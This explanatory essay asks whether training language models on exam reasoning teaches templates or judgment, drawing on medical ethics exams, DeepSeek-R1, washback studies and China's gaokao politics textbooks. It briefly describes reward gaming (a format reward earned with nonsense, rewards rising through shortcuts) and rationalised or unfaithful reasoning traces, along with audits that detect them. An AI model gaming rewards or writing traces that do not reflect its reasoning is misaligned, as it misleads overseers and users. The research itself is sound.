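# Does training on exam-preparation reasoning teach language models answer formats or judgment?

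## Exam answers, reasoning traces and what would count as judgment

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developers train it first on a very large amount of ordinary writing and then on narrower material meant to make it useful, much of which comes from exams. An exam has questions, usually an answer key (the published correct answers), and often worked solutions. Many of these exams cover mathematics or science. Others cover politics, law or professional ethics, and their answer keys may state an official conclusion, meaning a position on a contested matter that an exam authority or a government requires for full marks.

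A model trained on exam-preparation reasoning might learn to recognise a type of question and fill in a stock answer without working through the case, which is called template-matching, or it might learn to reason in a way that also works on cases that haven't appeared in exams. Teachers have long worried about template-matching in students. Education researchers use the term "washback" for an exam's effect on the teaching and learning that come before it.

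### One question, three things to train on

NHS England's *Multi-Specialty Recruitment Assessment (MSRA)* (2025) is a practice paper for an exam that doctors in the UK sit when they apply for specialist training. Clinical radiology shortlists its applicants on their scores in this exam, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *Specialties using MSRA*. Health Education England (2019), then responsible for training the health service's staff, described one part of the exam as a measure of "judgement in choosing more or less appropriate responses".

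In question 2 of that part, a junior doctor learns that Mr Ahmed, aged 62, has bowel cancer. Seven relatives are at his bedside. His eldest son has asked the doctor not to disclose a cancer diagnosis, because he feels his father could not cope. The candidate ranks four actions from most to least appropriate:

- A: see the son in a side room before speaking to Mr Ahmed, and discuss the reason for his request
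- B: have the ward clerk tell the son that the doctor must respect Mr Ahmed's autonomy
- C: ask the relatives to leave, so that the doctor can give Mr Ahmed the findings in private
- D: ask Mr Ahmed whether he would like his son present for the results

The answer is ADCB, and a developer could train a model on those four letters alone. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) notes that developers often adapt reasoning models on data that contain target answers without reasoning.

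A developer could also use the published explanation. In just under two hundred words, NHS England classes the scenario under empathy and sensitivity, cites the doctors' regulator, and explains the ranking from top to bottom. Seeing the son comes first because the doctor listens to him without promising to do as he asks. Asking Mr Ahmed about his son's presence respects his autonomy and still involves the son. Clearing the bedside doesn't take the son's request into account, and sending a message through the clerk comes last because it is dismissive of the son.

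The remaining option is a long reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before a final answer, which a model either writes or learns from. Nobody has published one for Mr Ahmed. A trace written without access to the answer key might start with D in first place, discuss whether Mr Ahmed has ever said how much he wants to know, return to the son's request, and end with an order that isn't necessarily ADCB.

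All three exist for one school mathematics problem. Question 29 of a 1981 American contest asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ when $a>1$. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1981 AMC 12 Problem 29* gives the answer, $\frac{\sqrt{4a-3}-1}{2}$, and a short solution, which squares the equation once, since $x$ cannot be negative, and then factorises. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training its reasoning models, prints part of a trace that one of them wrote for the same problem. Unlike the published solution, the trace includes a false start. The model squares twice, gets an awkward fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation.

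That difference comes partly from what the writer knew. A trace is forward if its writer could not see the answer and reverse if they could. Most published solutions are therefore reverse traces. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, observe that people usually write up a solution after they have solved the problem, and often put conclusions before the steps that support them. NHS England's rationale follows this order, giving the verdict on each option before the reason.

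Models write reverse traces too. Developers ask a model to fill in the steps because checked pairs of questions and answers are plentiful, while step-by-step derivations are scarce, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a generator trained on 10,000 conversations to write a derivation that ends at whatever answer it receives. Peng and colleagues write the source of such a trace as $P(R \mid Q, A)$, the probability of reasoning $R$ given the question $Q$ and the answer $A$. A model in use has only the question, so it must draw on $P(R \mid Q)$. Experimenters have tried to measure how much harm this mismatch does.

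### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define its reasoning version by the shape of the response, a trace followed by a final answer. For a question $x$ and a response $y$, the training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

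where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the fragment $y_t$ after the question and all the earlier fragments. The model gets a better score whenever it finds the next fragment of the example less surprising. In the standard form every fragment counts equally, so if the example is NHS England's rationale followed by its ranking, nearly all of the signal comes from the prose and very little from the four letters.

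Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no examples of reasoning. The model writes its own attempts, and a program extracts the final answer from each. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if that answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

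DeepSeek had its model attempt each question sixteen times. It scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts at Mr Ahmed's case end in ADCB. The average reward is 0.25, and those four each score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the four more likely and the text of the others less likely. The score does not depend on the reasoning, so an attempt that reached ADCB by thinking about what Mr Ahmed would want is reinforced as much as one that reached it by guessing what examiners like.

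DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic, where an answer that matches the reference is normally true. The same program could mark an ethics paper with a lettered key, but there a match means only that the model agrees with the examiner.

Developers often use both methods in one product line. A teacher model writes training examples, and a student model learns from them by supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's large model, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, was the teacher for a family of smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that several of these students were trained on about 800,000 samples. A student can therefore imitate forward traces, so imitation is not always training on rationalisations.

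### Three claims that can come apart

The worry that exam training teaches formats in place of judgment contains three separate claims.

One claim is that models learn the layout of an answer. The practice paper's rationales follow a pattern that models could copy. Each of the first ten opens with "This scenario is about" and then names professional integrity, empathy and sensitivity, or coping with pressure, in strict rotation.

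Another is that models learn to give the answer key's official position as the right one. Mr Ahmed's case shows why this could matter even in a fairly gentle example. A doctor could reasonably object that D should come first, because in A the doctor discusses a patient's care with a relative before the patient has had any say. A model that had simply learned the key would not raise this objection.

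The last claim is that exam training fails to teach judgment, meaning the ability to reach and support a sound answer in an unfamiliar case. The stronger claim that training damages judgment the model already had needs separate evidence. The practice paper shows how a model could score well without judgment. In questions 2, 3, 5 and 7, the top-ranked action is one in which the doctor asks or listens to someone: the son, a colleague who shouted at a nurse, a colleague whom a patient abused, and a colleague who refuses a vaccine. A model that always put the listening option first would get the top place right in all four without considering the people involved.

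Any of the three can hold without the others. DeepSeek's reward design scored layout and correctness separately. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another, equally weighted, for placing its reasoning between set markers, so it could earn the layout reward with nonsense between the markers. Official conclusions do not depend on layout either, because the letters ADCB can convey NHS England's position without any prose. Knowing an official conclusion does not rule out judgment, since a lawyer can report what a court held and then argue that the court was wrong. And a model that had learned neither the layout nor the official conclusions could still lack judgment and answer erratically.

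Evidence that a model has learned an answer format doesn't show that it has failed to learn to reason, for two reasons. First, a model generates each piece of text from the text before it, so a format that puts the facts before the ranking gives the model something to work from when it ranks the options. Second, fine-tuning continues to reduce prediction error after the model has learned the boilerplate. Once the model reliably predicts "This scenario is about", the remaining error is in the words that differ from case to case, which give the ranking and the reasons for it. To predict those words for a new question, the model needs some understanding of the case, but for a question it has seen many times, memorization would be enough. Yu and colleagues call it a central question of their field whether this kind of training teaches new reasoning or mainly its surface forms, and researchers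 are still divided.

### Four tests of judgment

A correct answer doesn't show that a model has learned judgment, because template-matching also produces correct answers. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* by scientists at Google DeepMind and several universities that distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Four tests apply this distinction to exam training in ethics and other subjects.

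**Test 1.** The answer should change when relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) states nearly the same condition for moral cases. An experimenter could rename Mr Ahmed, or have a nurse bring the message instead of the ward clerk, and the ranking should not change. Suppose instead that Mr Ahmed had told the staff a week earlier that he and his eldest son no longer speak, and that nobody should discuss his care with him. Ranking option A first would then be much harder to justify. A model that still answers ADCB has recognised a familiar question and ignored the new facts.

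Both halves of the test are necessary, since a model that answered ADCB to everything would be perfectly stable. A model can also fail by changing its answer whenever any detail changes, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats large shifts under morally irrelevant changes as a sign that genuine sensitivity is missing. Libert and colleagues add that if the harm in a case rises step by step while all else stays equal, the verdict may flip once, at some threshold, but must not swing back and forth. The test's weakness is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. This is easy for a detail like the day of the week, but much harder when people disagree about whether a fact is relevant.

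**Test 2: unfamiliar tasks.** If the model has learned a skill, it should improve on kinds of task that its training data did not contain. It matters how far the new task is from that data. Another ranking question from the same paper is close, a dilemma in a bank is further away, and a letter of advice to Mr Ahmed's son, with no options to rank, is further still. Novelty is also hard to guarantee. According to UAB Reporter, models have in effect already absorbed the standard moral test questions along with the experts' commentary on them, so experimenters have to write new ones.

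Testing for judgment also requires a finer measure than right or wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five parts: picking out the relevant features, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, combining them into a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. Exams rarely test the last of these, because the examiner has usually supplied all the facts the candidate needs. A doctor on a real ward would want to know what Mr Ahmed had already said about hearing bad news, and a model with judgment should include that question in its response.

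**Test 3 is whether the stated reasons affect the answer.** Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer. They have to intervene experimentally to establish it, because reading the trace is not enough. A statistical link between trace and answer is not enough either, since something else could be causing both, as *EKLAV* (2026) acknowledges of its own measurements.

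*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes one way to do it. A model explains a mathematics word problem with no answer key, with the right answer in a private note, or with a wrong answer in the note (the right answer plus one). When there is a note, the model is told to keep it private and write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem. The experimenters then cut the explanation short at various points and ask for an immediate answer. If the first few lines are already enough to recover the answer, the later steps may be only for show. They may also be honest working on an easy problem, so comparing the conditions is more informative than any single early answer. The same idea would work for Mr Ahmed's case, where experimenters could alter a reason in the middle of the trace and see whether the ranking changes.

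**Test 4: contested questions.** Where informed people disagree, the model should weigh the considerations and be able to say that the approved answer is disputed. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that existing evaluations capture the moral reasoning that advisers and autonomous agents need, and an answer key that permits only one ranking is a poor test of that reasoning. In Mr Ahmed's case, the model could respond well by giving ADCB as the ranking that earns the marks, explaining the argument for putting D first, and saying which ranking it finds more convincing.

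To pass, an answer must visibly weigh the two sides as well as list them, and the weighing must respond to the facts, as in test 1. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can write from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding a stable one, so writing a paragraph for each side may be easy for a model. A model can also fail by finding controversy where there is none. The 1981 algebra problem has one answer, so a model that called it a matter of perspective would be showing no judgment.

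## What studies of students show about preparing for exams

Most research on washback, the effect of exams on teaching and learning, concerns tests of English as a foreign language, whose scores often decide who may enter a university or settle in a country. Cheng, Sun and Ma (2015), in *Review of washback research literature within Kane's argument-based validation framework*, counted 123 publications between 1993 and 2013, 87 of them empirical. Many of these describe what teachers do in lessons. The best evidence on whether a gain on one exam carries over to another test comes from a smaller body of work by economists and testing specialists.

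### Whether washback exists

Writers on testing disagree about what washback covers. Green, in *Wagging the dog?* (2007), found that most treat the word as neutral, but some use it only for harm and others only for the changes an exam's designers intended. The psychologist Samuel Messick defined it more strictly as whatever a test leads teachers and learners to do that they "would not otherwise do", whether it helps or hinders learning. Allan (2020) points out in *Tests as Drivers of Change in Education* that what they would have done without the test is hypothetical. Researchers usually estimate it by recording how people taught and studied before the test was introduced.

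Until the 1990s, hardly anyone had watched lessons to see how tests affected them. People in the field generally believed that any test would affect all teachers and students, and affect them badly, according to Quevedo-Camargo in *Washback of Higher Education Language Exams*. That belief rested mainly on what people said about lessons. In their 1993 article *Does Washback Exist?*, the applied linguists Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall urged their colleagues to observe lessons themselves.

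A later trial in Kenya showed that teachers' accounts can be badly wrong. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a scheme that gave teachers prizes when their pupils did well in exams. Of the teachers interviewed, 75 per cent said they had set more homework because of the scheme. But pupils' reports of the homework they had been given the day before showed no difference between schools with and without it.

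Alderson and Wall broke the general belief in washback, the influence of tests on teaching and learning, into fifteen hypotheses that observation could test. Some concern a test's influence on what teachers teach, how and how deeply they teach it, and the rate and order in which they cover it. Others concern its influence on what learners learn, and how, how fast and how deeply they learn it. The rest concern attitudes, whether tests have washback only when their consequences are important, and whether washback reaches every teacher and learner or only some of them.

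### What changes in the classroom

Wall and Alderson studied the effects of a new school English exam that Sri Lanka introduced in 1988 along with new textbooks. Lessons had centred on grammar and general reading skills, and the exam was meant to encourage reading and writing for a practical purpose. The authorities had planned to assess speaking too, but dropped the plan as practically and politically impossible. After observing lessons, Wall and Alderson concluded that the exam had changed what teachers taught but not their methods. Glover, reviewing the same research, reports that teaching narrowed to the tested content, with more lesson time for reading and writing. Teachers seemed willing to do what the exam required, but many could not prepare pupils for all of it, or felt that they couldn't.

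Hong Kong's exam authority changed the oral paper in the main school-leaving exam in English for 1996. A role play and a group discussion replaced reading a dialogue aloud and talking about a picture, and the paper's weight rose from 10 to 18 per cent. For *Changing language teaching through language testing* (2005), Cheng filmed three teachers in 1994, when their classes were preparing for the old exam, and again in 1995 with the first pupils who would sit the new one. The table gives the share of class time in one oral lesson per teacher each year.

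| Teacher | Lecturing and explaining, 1994 | Lecturing and explaining, 1995 | Pair or group work, 1994 | Pair or group work, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 56% | 36% | 22% | 43% |
| Betty | 39% | 55% | 13% | 18% |
| Cathy | 81% | 53% | 3% | 14% |

All three teachers gave more time to the kind of activity that the new exam contained, but their lecturing time changed in different directions. Betty explained that she had known exactly what the old exam required, but nobody could predict the new questions, so she had to teach basic skills. Each of these figures rests on a single lesson per year, which is thin evidence. Across all the lessons that Cheng observed, the share of time pupils spent on their own activities changed little. It stayed at 39 per cent for Ada, fell from 38 to 34 per cent for Betty and rose from 14 to 19 per cent for Cathy.

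The recordings also show how a teacher can adopt an exam's content without its purpose. In one of her 1995 lessons, Betty talked at length about the language of discussion but never took the class through the steps of a discussion. She then had the pupils repeat words after her: discuss, decide, choose, suggest, recommend. In an interview, Cathy said of her teaching under the new exam, "Concerning the methods, no; but concerning the materials, yes."

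Researchers can isolate the effect of an exam by comparing years, or by watching the same teacher with an exam class and an ordinary one. Alderson and Liz Hamp-Lyons took the second approach at a language institute in the United States, where two teachers taught both regular English classes and classes for TOEFL, a test that foreign applicants take for American universities. According to Allan's summary, both teachers talked more in their TOEFL classes, gave students fewer chances to speak and used less pair work. But the two TOEFL classes also differed considerably from each other in how much time they spent on practice tests and on discussion. A third teacher, who was new to TOEFL, told the researchers that interaction was vital in such a class and described several techniques for it, but they did not observe her lessons.

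Yoshinori Watanabe found a similar split at a private exam school in Tokyo. Some Japanese university entrance papers relied heavily on translation and grammar, and others did not. One of the two teachers he observed translated and explained structures whichever paper his students would sit. The other adjusted his lessons to the paper. This difference suggests that the exam alone did not determine how they taught.

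Of the exam reforms studied, China's university entrance test in English had the least of its intended effect. The test, which dates from 1985, was partly meant to move schools away from grammar and rote vocabulary towards communication. Its writing task therefore specified a reader and a purpose, and for the first six years the marking criteria included appropriacy, meaning whether the style suited the situation. Luxia Qi studied how people understood the task and found that teachers and students ignored the situation. They thought the task was to pick the required points out of the instructions and write them neatly in correct sentences. The markers' own tips for a better score concerned handwriting, accuracy and key points. One teacher recommended that a student writing to a railway lost-property office should say "I would be very much obliged". Allan suggests that the influence ran the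 other way, and that existing habits of teaching and marking changed what the test measured.

Later reviews support the distinction between content and method. Tran (2025), in *What Can Teachers Learn From 35 Washback Studies?*, chose studies from 1990 to 2021 for their variety and concluded that tests change teaching materials and tasks, while methods depend more on a teacher's background and beliefs. According to Quevedo-Camargo, Alderson concluded in 2004 that tests affect content and materials more than method, and that teachers differ in how they teach exam classes. Al Hinai studied a newer English exam through a national survey and classroom observation, and found that an exam does not always change teaching in the way its sponsors want.

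Tran lists the Chinese test among those with no washback, which seems too strong. The reform did not produce the teaching its designers hoped for, but a class that practises neat handwriting for the markers is an example of washback by Messick's definition.

A new exam should change what teachers teach more easily than how they teach it, and the reason is fairly clear. A teacher can swap one practice book for another in a week, and in Hong Kong the publishers reorganised theirs to match the new exam papers. Running a good discussion takes skill that teachers cannot get from an exam. Cheng wrote in 2002 that teachers had learned from a new exam what they might do differently, but not how to do it. Teaching methods may therefore seem slow to change partly because teachers lack training.

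### Gains that stay on one test

Classroom studies rarely establish what students learned. Researchers need test scores for that, and rising scores can mislead because any test samples only part of a subject. As Green explains, teachers who can predict which part will be tested can concentrate on it, and people who read the scores as a measure of the whole subject will then overestimate what students know. This problem, called score inflation, became a public embarrassment in the United States in the 1980s, when every state scored above the published national average. According to the testing researcher Robert Linn, scores are usually low when a test is new, climb as schools adapt to it, drop when another test replaces it, and then climb again.

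A second test of the same subject can help show whether students' gains extend beyond the test they prepared for. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, compared results on two tests under a Kentucky scheme that rewarded teachers for their students' results. According to Glewwe and colleagues, he estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, and much smaller gains on one that did not.

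The Kenyan trial is stronger evidence because it assigned schools at random. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools in two western districts. The prizes were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary and depended on the school's average in government exams, almost all of which were multiple choice. Pupils in all 100 schools also sat the charity's own exams, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year, most of the questions in these exams were fill-in-the-blank.

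By that second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the government exams than pupils in the comparison schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. On the charity's exams the difference was close to zero. However, the gain on the government exams was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the effects on the two exams differed.

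Other results from the trial add to the evidence that the effect was narrow. The charity's English paper in the second year included four fairly hard multiple-choice questions among seventy fill-in-the-blank ones. Pupils in the prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to answer any given multiple-choice question correctly, compared with a statistically insignificant 2.2 points for the fill-in-the-blank questions. They were also more likely to get at least one of the four multiple-choice questions right, which suggests that they had learned not to leave blanks. The largest gains came in a combined paper on geography, history and Christian religion, where memorising probably helps most. Headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions, but teachers were no more likely to be at school when the researchers visited unannounced.

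Schools could raise their scores on the prize formula more easily than they could improve pupils' knowledge. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away, the charity gave each absent pupil 15 marks out of 100 on each multiple-choice paper. A pupil who guessed every answer would be expected to earn 25, so schools could raise their average by persuading absent pupils to turn up and guess. Schools' scores on the formula rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the second year, and Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the rise to more pupils sitting the exams. The advantage on the formula disappeared after the prizes stopped.

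Preparing for a test doesn't reliably raise scores on it. Green compared preparation courses for IELTS (an English test that many universities require) with general academic English courses for incoming university students, and found that the students who had prepared for the test had no clear advantage in writing scores. But studies of coaching for American college admission tests found gains of 0.15 to 0.40 standard deviations. This may be because coaching for a multiple-choice test can teach tricks that a general course wouldn't, whereas students who spend two months writing essays in a general course are already practising for an essay test.

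### Essays with gaps in them

For this reason many testing specialists have favoured essays over multiple choice, but essays have shortcuts too. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes one that candidates use in the Pearson Test of English, a computer-marked exam that people take for study, work and residency. The test draws on a large pool of questions, so memorising a complete essay for each one is impractical. Candidates instead memorise a template, a fixed text with slots for the topic.

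One essay template that the researchers found online has about 225 words of fixed text and four gaps. It opens with a "colossal upsurge" in the number of people who hold the view written in the first gap. The text then rejects that view and ends by calling the benefits of whatever fills the last gap "too great to ignore". The benefits listed in between are productivity, prosperity, responsibility and perseverance. A candidate could fill the gaps with free bus travel or compulsory military service, and the argument would be the same. This is template-matching, and it fails the first test of judgment from the previous section because the reasons do not change when the facts do.

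Pearson's researchers built a detector that compares short runs of words in an essay with a list of known templates and with the question itself, allowing for small alterations. It then measures how much of the essay is left as the candidate's own writing. They trained a classifier on 213 essays and tested it on another 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 essays that human experts had marked as heavily templated, and none of the other 51. The researchers set it to be cautious because a candidate could lose a university place over a false accusation.

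Human readers also find it hard to tell whether an essay is templated. In a separate set of 4,000 essays, two readings agreed 77 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Samant and colleagues note that readers often give the writer the benefit of the doubt when they first meet a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. Anyone judging a model's answers faces the same problem. They can tell little from one fluent answer about whether the model worked through the case, but much more from a hundred answers to different questions.

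After Pearson released the detector, the share of essays it caught began to fall because candidates switched to new templates, as influencers spread the word that "the algorithm had changed". Detections jumped after each update to the detector, then declined again. One encouraging change was that online advice increasingly told candidates to write about the actual question and to put more than single words in the gaps. If a template's gaps need enough correct and relevant English, using it well starts to require some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

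Students can also pick up a milder version without cheating. In Sixth Tone's *Why 'Gaokao' Students Score Full Marks for Bad English* (2017), an American who taught writing at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described first-year students who had done extremely well in the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. One student could write an opening paragraph as soon as they saw the question, because the openings for certain questions were nearly all the same. Others listed the features that earned marks, such as advanced words and sentences longer than necessary. Some invented personal stories to support a point.

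They had also learned to weigh both sides of an issue and to soften their main claims with words like "perhaps". Weighing both sides is part of the fourth test of judgment, so it matters that students can learn to do it as a habit for exams. The essay is a single teacher's account, the kind of evidence that Alderson and Wall distrusted. But it is more hopeful than its title suggests. The lecturer reports that after a week or two and a few exercises, the students began to see the use of short sentences. They could drop the habit they had learned for the exam, at least with a teacher who asked for something else.

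### When preparing for an exam helps

Teaching to a test does not have to be bad. Green lists motivation and clearer targets among its accepted benefits. He says the idea of a test worth teaching to goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1921 that students would work for marks and that schools could offer "such as are worth working for". Dylan Wiliam, an education researcher, turned this idea into a standard under which teaching to a test is acceptable if, among other things, it also improves performance on other assessments of the same abilities. He conceded that no test fully meets this standard.

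The best evidence that a real scheme can come close is a randomised trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman. As in Kenya, teachers offered money for higher scores held more preparation sessions but did not attend more often. But their pupils also did better on questions in an unfamiliar format designed to measure conceptual understanding, and in subjects for which teachers received no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues are cautious about this result because some of the questions were multiple choice, so general test-taking skills might have helped. They also suggest that the countries might differ because the Kenyan prizes depended on a whole school's average, which may have encouraged teachers to raise scores in ways that took little effort, while stronger rewards for individual teachers may make it worthwhile to improve learning.

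The Hong Kong lessons show smaller signs of benefit. Ada's class spent 31 per cent of an oral lesson practising for the exam in 1994 and 56 per cent in 1995, but the practice had changed from reading aloud and describing pictures to talking in groups. Betty thought her students' responses had become more natural, and her school started an English week in which they could speak to one another. Such conversation prepares students for the exam and is also a reasonable way to learn to speak English. The paper on the Kenyan trial reports no harm to broader learning and suggests that the trial may have given poorer children the practice that better-off ones already had.

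Stronger claims rest on weaker evidence. Arthur Hughes reported beneficial washback from an English test for entry to a university in Istanbul, and Tirth Khaniya reported it from an exam in Nepal. Alderson and Wall objected that such studies had not examined what changed in class. In 2004, Alderson still considered evidence of positive washback scarce. The case for harm has had the same weakness. In a 1998 review, William Mehrens judged the research too weak to show that tests caused the way teachers taught, let alone bad teaching. Poor teacher training or a crowded timetable could also explain the same lessons.

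The studies of students suggest that preparing for an exam builds a wider ability when the practice requires that ability, as group discussion requires speaking. They also suggest that when there is an easier way to get the marks, at least some teachers and students will take it.

### How far models resemble students

Students and models are most alike when both are trained to match a fixed answer key. The Kenyan prize formula resembled reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because it rewarded a school's score regardless of how the school achieved it. Scores under the formula rose mainly because more children sat the exam, and a model's reward can also rise through a shortcut. Supervised fine-tuning is more like memorising sample answers, and a format shared by thousands of worked solutions is as easy to learn as the fixed text of a template essay.

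Developers therefore have the same reason as the Kenyan researchers to use a second test, because a change of format alone may make a gain disappear.

Much of the washback literature doesn't carry over to language models because it is about teachers. In Hong Kong and Sri Lanka, exams changed what teachers taught more than how they taught, partly because teachers lacked the training to teach differently. A model learns directly from its training data. If the data contain long reasoning traces, these include examples of method, which the model may copy along with the content. The classroom finding therefore gives no reason to expect that exam training will leave a model's way of reasoning unchanged.

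Students and models also differ in motive. A candidate memorises a template because a visa depends on the score and learning English takes longer, and finds a new template when the old one stops working. A model has no such motive. Training moves its parameters in whichever direction improves the score. A school can relieve the pressure on students by making an exam count for less, as Tran does in her own writing course, where the midterm and the final are each worth 5 points out of 100. With a model, the developer has to change the examples or the reward. A similar contest over templates could still arise if a developer trained a model against a detector, because the training would reward whatever the detector missed.

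Students also have limited hours. The narrowing in Sri Lanka happened because tested reading took time away from other things. A developer can add exam questions to a model's training without removing anything. The added training may still weaken the model's earlier abilities, but it would do so by changing shared parameters, so the size of the loss can't be calculated from how training time is divided.

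Language models train on far more examples than students do, which could lead them either to memorise answers or to learn a more general approach. A student might get through a few dozen past papers, while some of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained learned from about 800,000 samples. Candidates for Pearson's test turned to templates because nobody could memorise an essay for every question in the pool. A large model can retain far more, so it may be able to store whole answers where a student would need a formula. But a formula that gets a student through thirty similar questions will fail on many of 800,000 varied ones, and those failures push the model towards a more general approach. Which effect is larger depends on how varied the questions are, and a large stock of exam questions may repeat the same few types.

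Models are much easier to study than students in one respect, because an experimenter can make two copies of the same model, train only one on exam material, and give both the same unfamiliar test. The Kenyan trial took two years and 100 schools, and its estimate of the difference between its two exams was still imprecise.

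## What politics and ethics exams teach students to write and believe

In a politics exam, the opinion a candidate expresses can earn marks, whereas a template essay for an English test works with any opinion. Politics is one of the subjects in China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, which some ten million school-leavers take each year. Howlett explains in *Meritocracy, Political Legitimacy, and the National College Entrance Exam in China* (2023) that gaokao results largely decide who gets into university. Candidates therefore have good reason to learn the approved position, whether or not they agree with it.

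### How a politics answer earns its marks

Examiners usually mark written politics answers from a marking scheme, a list of points that each carry marks. In China, the obvious source of those points is the politics textbooks, which are the same in nearly every province. The textbooks that provinces adopted from 2004 include a new section on orderly and disorderly political participation. According to these books, participation is orderly when citizens balance their rights against their duties, obey the law and accept the leadership of the Communist Party, and disorder follows "inevitably" without that leadership. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), who translate the passage in *Curriculum and Ideology*, found that the official outline of what the gaokao may cover had changed to match the new books. The additions included the channels through which citizens can take part in political life.

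Suppose candidates must assess the actions of villagers who block the road to the township office because they think their elected head has sold common land too cheaply. A candidate could give a stock answer that citizens have a right to supervise village affairs, that rights come with duties, that blocking a road is disorderly participation because it breaks the law, and that the villagers should use lawful channels under the Party's leadership. All four points come from the textbook, and a candidate could write them after reading little more than the words "villagers" and "block". The same answer would fit strikers at a factory gate or parents protesting outside a school, with one or two nouns changed.

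To judge the case, a candidate would need to consider things that the stock answer skips, such as whether the villagers had already complained through a lawful channel, whether anyone replied, and whether the township office had any say over the sale. A good candidate could use such facts to recommend one channel over another, and this might earn marks under a generous marking scheme. But a candidate who argued that every lawful channel had failed and that the blockade was justified would contradict the textbook's official conclusion, however well the facts supported the argument.

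One argument for exams that reward memorised points is fairness. According to Howlett, people from rural families see the gaokao as fair because it relies on memorisation, so anyone with the textbooks can succeed. Attempts to select for creativity tend to favour city children, who have more chances to do things like hands-on scientific research.

### A daughter reports her father

The gaokao's Chinese-language exam sometimes uses an ethics case as its essay prompt. In 2015, candidates taking one national version had to read a news story about a man whose daughter reported him to the police for using his phone on the highway, then write a letter to one of the people involved. The example comes from *The State’s Anonymous Essay*, an analysis of 338 gaokao essay prompts by a writer who collected and classified them alone.

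A stock letter would praise the daughter for putting public safety above family feeling, assure her that her father will one day be grateful, and close with a line about the rule of law. The same letter could be sent to the father with only the pronouns changed.

The candidate still has more to decide here than in the case of Mr Ahmed, where NHS England's answer key fixes the order of four actions. To write to the father, the candidate has to work out what a man whose daughter has just reported him could bear to read, and might also ask whether the daughter had tried to persuade him first. The stock letter fails the test of changing with the facts. If the father had been phoning for an ambulance, the daughter's decision would look quite different, but the letter could stay the same.

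Exam authorities know about stock answers, and 42 per cent of the recent prompts that survive in full include an instruction not to write to a formula. Students who practise from the official explanations published with the answers can also learn an official framing that the question did not contain. The main 2025 prompt contained none of the official vocabulary searched for in the analysis, but its official explanation used the phrase "a nation's soul".

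Official discourse also appears in the prompts, most often in those that set a definite task. The analyst found it in 2 per cent of the most open prompts and 51 per cent of the most prescriptive ones. These figures depend on one person's reading. A mechanical search for 26 official terms missed 28 of the 49 prompts the analyst had marked as containing official discourse, mainly because those prompts recounted national achievements without using the terms.

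### A new textbook, province by province

None of this shows that students believe what they write. Cantoni and colleagues provide the best evidence that some of them come to believe it, using the introduction of the new politics textbooks as a natural experiment.

The government had said openly that it wanted to change students' views. The chair of the committee that rewrote the textbook called it "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students". The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. "Democracy" rose from 11 to 282, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67.

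Four provinces introduced the books in 2004, and all the others except Shanghai followed in stages until 2010. Only students entering senior high school switched. Those a year ahead kept the old books for all three years and sat a gaokao based on them. In the spring of 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Of the 1,954 usable responses, 619 came from students of the old curriculum and 1,335 from students of the new one. About 94 per cent of respondents picked out the textbook cover expected for their province and year of entry.

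Hebei, which switched in 2009, illustrates the method. Hebei students who entered high school that year used the new books, and those who had entered in 2008 used the old ones. A simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the books with the effect of being a year younger. Sichuan did not switch until 2010, so its 2008 and 2009 entrants differed in age but had the same books. Subtracting the Sichuan difference from the Hebei difference removes the effect of age, and comparing students within each province removes whatever is always different about Hebei. Across all the provinces, the calculation is

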